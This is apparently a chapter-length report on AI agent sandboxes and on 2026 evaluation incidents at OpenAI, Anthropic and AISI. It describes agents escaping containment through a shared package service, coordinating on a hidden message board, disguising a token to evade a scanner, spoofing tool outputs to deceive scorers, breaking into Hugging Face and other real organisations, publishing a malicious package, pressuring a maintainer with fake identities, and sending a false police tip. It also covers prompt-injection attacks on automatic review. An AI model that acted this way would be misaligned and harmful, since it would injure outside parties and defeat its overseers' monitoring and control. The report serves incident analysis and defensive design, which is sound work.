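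In the cloud version, a set-up phase can use the network and the project's secrets to install software. Before the agent starts, the system removes the secrets and, unless the customer allows internet access, disconnects the network. This prevents the agent from leaking the secrets, but it also means the agent can't get a password it needs halfway through the task.

These defaults were still in place in late summer 2026. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that recent Linux versions refuse a file request when the sandbox cannot work out which rule applies. In *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, OpenAI recommends that users start by approving requests themselves and says that desktop users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. Claude Code does roughly the opposite, with automatic review on by default and the sandbox optional.

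The difference affects which actions are reviewed. Auto-review examines only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it doesn't check edits inside the project, even harmful ones. Claude Code's classifier also skips these edits, but it examines shell commands wherever they act.

For its own staff, OpenAI allows some destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its published sample configuration allows every address under openai.com. By Anthropic's reasoning, this gives the agent access to every function of every service at those addresses. What happened with Cowork is therefore a reason to check whose account each request uses. OpenAI ties Codex logins to its company workspace, but it does not make clear whether this restriction also covers commands the agent runs.

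### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) shows how a new model can change how well a sandbox works. The company had given some staff access to an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a workaround.

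In one case the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but competitors had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

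Earlier models had apparently stayed in the sandbox because they stopped trying to escape. The lack of past escapes is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the next model, especially if that model can work on a task for far longer.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Even Schneider's two-state monitor can in principle remember earlier steps, but in practice it is hard to tell which sequences are harmful.

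OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. A separate monitor now follows each whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no rates. It rated all the actions they missed as low in severity, but one was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but it might have done so otherwise. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

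### Checks by outsiders

Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for others to know how far to trust them. Still, outsiders had found the trust-prompt flaws and the approved-domain route before Anthropic wrote about them. The account can't show how many faults remain unreported, and neither company has published how often its agents cause harm per session or per user.

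Outside researchers have since bypassed the automatic review in both products. The AI Now Institute showed that a malicious software library could make Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex with Auto-review, run an attacker's code when a user asked the agent to check the library for security problems.

In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley discusses an attack that security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2026. It succeeded in three of five runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five runs. A test that Anthropic had commissioned a month earlier recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts. The results are compatible because the test's 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's attack. Each step in his attack looked reasonable by itself, which is the same difficulty OpenAI had with its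 persistent model.

Anthropic's main advice is to set hard limits around the agent first and influence its behaviour second. In an independent experiment relevant to this advice, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a page of written rules, like those developers leave in a project for agents to read, with a gate that blocked forbidden requests. He switched off the products' own permission prompts, so the results don't measure their effect.

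Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules and twice with them. The gate blocked every request. When agents had no gate and were given a neutral text instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, agents given the rules always worked behind the gate at the three boundaries that involved requests to this service. Dhuri therefore could not tell whether the rules alone would have restrained them there.

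Written rules can also lower an agent's performance. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when the rules were present, because it followed one of them instead of the task's instructions. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported success and passed its own tests but failed more than half of the hidden ones. The other three agents' scores hardly changed.

Dhuri's own set-up also exposed access keys for four AI companies to every agent. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key.

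## Incident report: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

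OpenAI published a technical account on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to their report, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

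### The test environment as designed

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack that uses it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that the target system protects. The target runs in a separate container from the agent.

| Design choice | Need it served |
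|---|---|
| A separate container for each run, with tools such as a shell and Python | Each agent gets a usable computer and stays isolated from the others |
| No direct internet access | Agents cannot contact forbidden sites or send out traffic that nobody can trace |
| An internal package service, shared by many runs | Agents can install software without contacting public sites, and installation is more reliable |
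| Production safeguards switched off | Evaluators can measure the model's full hacking ability |
| Very large reasoning budgets for some agents | Evaluators can see what the model achieves when it has plenty of time |

Each choice makes sense by itself, but the package service was the weak point. It was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of the commercial product Artifactory. It had to contact the internet to fetch packages, and many runs used the same login. Wijk and colleagues report that the product does not hide one user's activity from another, so agents in separate containers could notice each other through it. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call only confined or trusted programs, so OpenAI was trusting this service completely.

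### From May to 20 July

The service first became a channel between runs and a route to the internet during training work unrelated to ExploitGym, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task needed blocked web files tried to get out through the package service and failed | |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | |
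| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service | |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made the service crash | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the known flaw |
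| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | |
| 10–13 July | Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and, from 11 July, broke into its production systems | |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Another monitoring alert led staff to begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

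Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but did so as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

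According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the May and June observations were among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Stopping the run on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI paused its hacking evaluations in early July and repaired the flaw it had found, but within about a day of the restart, agents were online again through a different, previously unknown flaw. A pause would have helped much more if OpenAI had used it to cut the service off from the internet.

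The repair also left OpenAI's internal model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it while agents could use the first message board and the route to the internet. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages, but agents running on that model soon found another way to leave notes.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

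$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

At most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks can have appeared on the board. Agents seem to have rarely used it unless they were stuck.

Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible. A vulnerability can be real and still give an attacker no way to retrieve the flag, which is not always easy to tell in advance. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, since even 30% would be about 269 tasks, 71 more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have obtained some correct flags in an unintended way. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, not how the agent got it.

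OpenAI also gave agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than those in its products, and found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and join the board. A longer run gives an agent more time to exhaust the honest approaches and to come across the board, so the result doesn't show that long reasoning itself makes a model less willing to follow rules.

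These are observations of one incident, and OpenAI has not reported rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks. But the agents' reasoning supports a causal link. One agent started the main message board after concluding that its task was impossible, and asked for ideas in its first message. Another agent gave this justification for joining the attack: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

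Impossible tasks had already shaped the model in training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a specified time on a practice social-media site, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Agents behaved this way most often when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken.

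A gap in an interface can thus do more than lower a score. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, the agent without an ordering tool filed a support ticket, which was wrong but harmless. But a model that has been rewarded for working around such gaps may treat the next one as part of the task. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but can't ensure, at the scale of its training runs, that every problem is solvable.

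### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and obtained more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

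They agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove agents to look for other routes. They also found that the agents together achieved things a single agent probably couldn't have. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and assigned them work. Some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their work would be scored and how to fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task. But their instructions said that only the intended vulnerability counted, and the benchmark's published paper led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts to check.

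The agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If they had known this, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded high scores that did not measure hacking ability. A scorer that checked how the agents got the flags would have made the scores more valid, but the agents would still have had a reason to deceive it.

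The evidence for this motive is good but indirect. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The categories overlap, since an agent might want such records to learn about scoring, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

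The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made a tool return a false result. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests like this one, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be compatible, because an accurate log of a tool's output is still misleading if the agent has tampered with the tool. Keeping a log outside the sandbox protects it from editing but doesn't guarantee that the recorded output is genuine.

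Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned changes or check OpenAI's own account, and they could not run the internal model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their picture of the agents' motives may be too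 charitable.

### The production harness

The agents had none of the protections that OpenAI's customers get, such as the instructions that tell Codex to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned ExploitGym task. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it normally gives research models with a production harness and its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any request). In preliminary experiments, the production harness and prompt could cut the rate of such attacks more than 100-fold.

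This is a very large effect for a change that requires no retraining, but OpenAI doesn't report the rates, the number of runs or which models it tested. Its use of "can" may mean that 100-fold is the best case. It also calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The harness and the instructions changed together, so it's unclear which made the difference.

If the finding holds up, a test without the production harness is weak evidence of how often the same model would attack outside systems in a product. A low rate under the production harness is likewise weak evidence of how the model behaves when a developer replaces the instructions, as OpenAI's own researchers routinely do. Evaluators need both measurements, with stronger containment when they test the version without protections.

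It also raises the question of whether OpenAI had to switch everything off. OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it found that they would have flagged the work on ExploitGym itself. An instruction to attack only the assigned target serves a different purpose, and evaluators could probably keep it without hiding much of the model's skill. OpenAI could settle the question by reporting whether the production harness lowers ExploitGym scores, but it has not done so. Dhuri's experiment, in which written rules lowered Codex's performance on an unrelated coding task, is a reason to measure the effect.

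At this scale, containment would still be necessary even with better instructions. Suppose an evaluator launches 20,000 agents and 3.5% of them, or 700, would attack an outside system. If better instructions cut that rate 100-fold, seven agents would still be expected to attack. Seven would be far less able to organise a large attack, but the chance that at least one attempts an attack is still above 99% if agents act independently. In this incident, a single agent started the main message board, and a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others.

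OpenAI also tested Codex's Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Like the harness result, this is preliminary. An attack is also easier to recognise in records that investigators have already identified as part of one.

### Whether the sandbox held

The early disclosures suggested that the sandbox itself had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July that the design of OpenAI's sandboxes "was not the problem" and blamed the package service, which OpenAI had deliberately made available to the agents. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, had given a public talk on the company's sandboxes on 1 July, almost three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident. He argued for microVMs rather than containers or gVisor, and warned that an overzealous model might try to gain full control of its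 system.

OpenAI's fuller account in August makes this reading harder to defend. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through the package service instead. The container had failed, while the virtual machine's isolation and the block on direct connections apparently held. On 19 July, other agents also escaped from a container that ran the package service and took control of the machine hosting it.

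The agents got out through the service, not by escaping their containers. They had been reaching the internet that way since May, and did so again on 8 July, before OpenAI records any agent breaking out of its own container. A perfect container would have left that route open, but it would have prevented the most advanced falsification of tool results, which required agents to get into the surrounding virtual machine.

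Whether the sandbox held therefore depends on what counts as part of it. If the sandbox is only the box around each agent's code, it partly held, and the service beside it failed. But a sandbox is supposed to limit which networks the code can reach, and by that standard the service was part of the sandbox and containment failed. The broader definition is more useful because developers can use it to decide what to inspect. Moving every agent into a stronger virtual machine while leaving the service in place would have fixed only the less important weakness.

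The Stack also quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, who considers the agents' access to the service unnecessary. He would have people or other agents fetch the packages and put them in a read-only location. That would have closed both routes, because the agents couldn't have left notes there or used it to fetch pages from the internet. It would also slow down any agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package.

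The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that the environment was being monitored, contrary to what Keirstead suspected. The monitoring detected the problem, but nobody drew the right conclusion in time.

### The redesign and its costs

OpenAI began by cutting connections on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym, required every research container to run in a microVM, and initially denied the containers all outbound network access. It later removed the package service from this environment.

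The permanent design requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers control network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines, so an agent that gets past the first is still restricted by the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet through another system, except for a cached web service for specific work.

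The second network layer helps only if no single weakness can defeat both layers. Axios reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's infrastructure, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be able to weaken both containment and detection. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly to find such shared weaknesses.

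Monitoring will cover more of the research environment and include the models' written reasoning during training and evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The new rule for handling alerts may matter more, because on 27 June the responders confirmed that the activity was real and still let it continue. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

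These changes have already interrupted some of OpenAI's research. It disabled ExploitGym and did not automatically reopen other hacking evaluations, even lower-risk ones. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it. Axios reported in August that some other model work remained paused and that the release of Astra was delayed.

The lasting drawbacks are harder to estimate, and OpenAI gives no figures. Without a package service, researchers presumably have to load software before a run begins, which is harder for long tasks. A 30-minute limit will also interrupt harmless experiments whenever staff can't explain an alert in time.

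Pressure to restore convenience will probably focus on the cached web service, which OpenAI kept because some research needs web content. Other projects can apply case by case to use it, including to fetch live pages. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used an earlier version of that access to reach Hugging Face, where they used exposed credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to other websites.

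## Incident reports: evaluations that reached the live internet

OpenAI's agents had to escape their sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In other 2026 evaluations, agents attacked or deceived real organisations without escaping, because they already had internet access. Some evaluators had left access open by mistake, and others had allowed it on purpose so that agents could download tools or use real websites. Agents also strayed when part of a test was broken and they could not finish the task as intended.

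| Evaluation | Why the agent was online | What the instructions said about the network | Runs known to have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises for Claude models | Configuration mistake | The agent had no internet access | 7 |
| Hacking exercises for OpenAI models | Configuration mistake | The agent had no internet access | Not given |
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI allowed it | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet | 10 of 122 |
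| Anthropic's web tasks | The tasks used real websites | Varied by task | Not given |

### Internet access left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own hacking evaluations for runs in which Claude could have got online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 such runs. Claude broke into real systems in six of them, which involved three models and affected three organisations.

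All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied the practice environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that this was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have internet access, and neither noticed until Anthropic's review in late July.

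The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in each run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. The third, an internal research model, lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped once it concluded the company was real.

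Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which an agent with internet access attacks someone, because many of the runs may never have been online. Anthropic does not say how many were.

The search also missed some runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

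Nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, so someone could have looked at them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the same outside partner, Irregular, built all four evaluations. The partner's mistake also affected OpenAI, whose models got online during Irregular's tests after a prompt had told them they couldn't (OpenAI, 2026). One of them exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. This case is so similar to the Opus 4.7 one that they may have been the same exercise, though neither developer says so.

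Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network settings before each evaluation. That check would probably have prevented all of these incidents, since the models simply used an existing connection.

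### What a false statement about the network does

Telling an agent that it has no internet access can make it more dangerous if the statement is false. A model that would not attack a real company may attack one it believes is simulated. Realistic details don't show the model that the company is real, because evaluators deliberately put such details into simulations.

The false statement also obscures what the test measures. Suppose evaluators want to know $r$, the probability that a model attacks a system it takes to be real. If it takes the system for a simulation with probability $b$, and then attacks with probability $s$, they will observe attacks at the rate

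$$o = b s + (1-b)\,r$$

With $b = 95\%$ and $s = 50\%$, the observed rate is 47.5% if the model never attacks a system it takes to be real ($r = 0$), and 52.5% if it always does ($r = 1$). Telling these two cases apart would take about 800 runs, even if the evaluators knew $b$ and $s$ exactly. A prompt that makes the model more confident that it is in a simulation raises $b$ and makes $r$ even harder to estimate.

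The formula treats the model's belief as given. Anthropic did much the same in July, when it accepted the models' repeated statements that everything was simulated and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew this assessment in September. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and that they were reckless about the possible harm.

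In the clearest case, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then convinced itself that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the surrounding transcript, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for about 1% of its actions.

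Anthropic also restarted its models from points in the recorded runs after changing something in the text:

| Model | Change to the recorded run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
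| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | None | Stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopped in none |
| Research model | Reasoning that opens by stating that the situation is real | Stopped in all |

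When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of responses in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed near 45%, so a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real can't fully explain what it did.

In July, Anthropic took comfort that its most recent model had stopped by itself. The research model's result makes this less reassuring. If the model stops in only 5.5% of replays from that point, it may have been lucky, although a long run offers many chances to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It did so far less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

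These experiments may exaggerate the models' persistence, because each replay starts from a transcript in which the model is already misbehaving. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the output and could not check all of it by hand. Its attempts to read the models' internal states weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but one of the tools sometimes produces false information.

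To compare newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of how they would act on a system they believed was real.

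Anthropic now recommends that prompts give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A misconfigured network makes the claim false, but the instruction still applies. The instruction may weaken over a long run, however. The reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns in these replays, and Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. An instruction at the start might keep the model from beginning such a plan at all, but the replays did not test this.

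### Internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. The *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work much like a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI had judged the combination of open access and disabled filters acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

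Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

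Another agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts left behind for them. AISI had kept the runs in separate virtual machines, but agents could still store information on a public website for other runs to find, as agents at OpenAI had done with the package service.

The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison between models. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions began with a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without that token, the model's count might have been lower. The other action exposed a server with attack code to the public internet, but the set-up did not work.

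AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since there was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, in which AISI concludes that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real-world harm. A maintainer was suspicious, and a member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI does not attribute the outcome to its own controls, and it writes that the margin was narrow in several cases.

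No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. The sandbox held completely by the narrower of the two definitions that the Hugging Face case raised. It did not limit what the agents could reach on the internet because nobody had configured it to.

The incident also casts doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks to attack and listed several systems as off limits. Listing targets apparently does not make clear what a persistent agent may do to reach them. The prompt did not specify how the agents could use the internet, and AISI lists this omission among the causes.

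Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed cases on the same day as AISI. AISI has since begun adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It already restricted network access in its other evaluations, and it now requires a justification each time internet access is allowed.

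### Ordinary tasks on real websites

The incidents so far all came from exercises in which the agent's job was to hack something. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported milder problems in evaluations and internal work unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal gives several examples.

- Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation.
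- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- Mythos 5 obtained public data for which a local government charges a fee.
- Several models got around a limit that Anthropic had placed on its web-access tools, partly to block prompt injection.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, but the web page it was working from described no suspect. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

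Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July, but the police department's system marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The department called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic regards these cases as much less serious than the break-ins, and most of them probably are. They are also closer to what customers ask agents to do. The repeated form submissions look like an ordinary interface mistake. The model seems to have wrongly predicted what a button would do, and the purchasing clerk's agent could make the same mistake when ordering valves.

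Some of the websites belong to US federal, state and local government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier restriction had covered only hacking tests and some other high-risk evaluations. The company dropped some public benchmarks and moved others offline. It plans to keep the cutoff in place until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It announced no change to web access in its products.

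### When part of the test is broken

Several agents went beyond their intended targets after something in the test went wrong. The internal research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy either failed to load or was accidentally closed by the model. At AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in several runs to believe that the exercise could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

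OpenAI had seen the same tendency in training. If evaluators block the network but keep a task that needs it, agents tend to look for other routes. Evaluators who cut off access therefore have to change those tasks too, and Anthropic did drop or convert some of its own.

AISI found unsanctioned actions even in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so broken tasks don't explain all of these actions.

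As a simple remedy, Anthropic tried adding an instruction that let the research model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and the model could justify stopping. The model stopped within four turns in every replay that began when it found that its target was gone. When replays began later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of them.

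Giving the agent a way to stop also makes its score easier to interpret. Reporting that a target is unavailable shows that the agent understood the situation, but if it strays from the task instead, the failure could have many causes. A model might also give up on tasks that are hard but possible, so evaluators would have to check its reasons for stopping. Anthropic now also asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each exercise is solvable.

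### How far to close the network

The main argument for testing offline is that the people an agent contacts online never agreed to take part in the test. The maintainer of the open-source project and the Philadelphia police were doing ordinary work when an agent under test approached them. Evaluators run these tests because they don't yet know what a new model will do, so they have little basis for promising outsiders that it will do no harm. Hacking tests are riskier because they often run without the filters that customers' agents have.

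The counterargument is that an agent built to use the internet will end up there anyway. If its maker never tests it on live sites, it will first encounter an unexpected confirmation page in a customer's session, perhaps with the customer's money at stake. Anthropic's cutoff leaves its products online, so it protects outsiders from an agent's mistakes during tests but not from the same mistakes in use. It also makes some comparisons between models harder, since the public web-search benchmarks developers use for them run on the live internet by default.

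The evaluators disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic describes its cutoff as temporary and has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. AISI wants to keep tests realistic but restrict internet access. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests. The open questions are when access should return and who has to show that it is safe.

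Whether an evaluation needs live internet access probably depends on the test. AISI opened the internet in its hacking exercise partly so that agents could fetch tools, but evaluators can often supply tools in advance or through a restricted source. The case for using real websites is stronger when testing an agent that fills in forms, and evaluators can test it with the same safeguards that customers get.

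### Copies, recordings and monitored access

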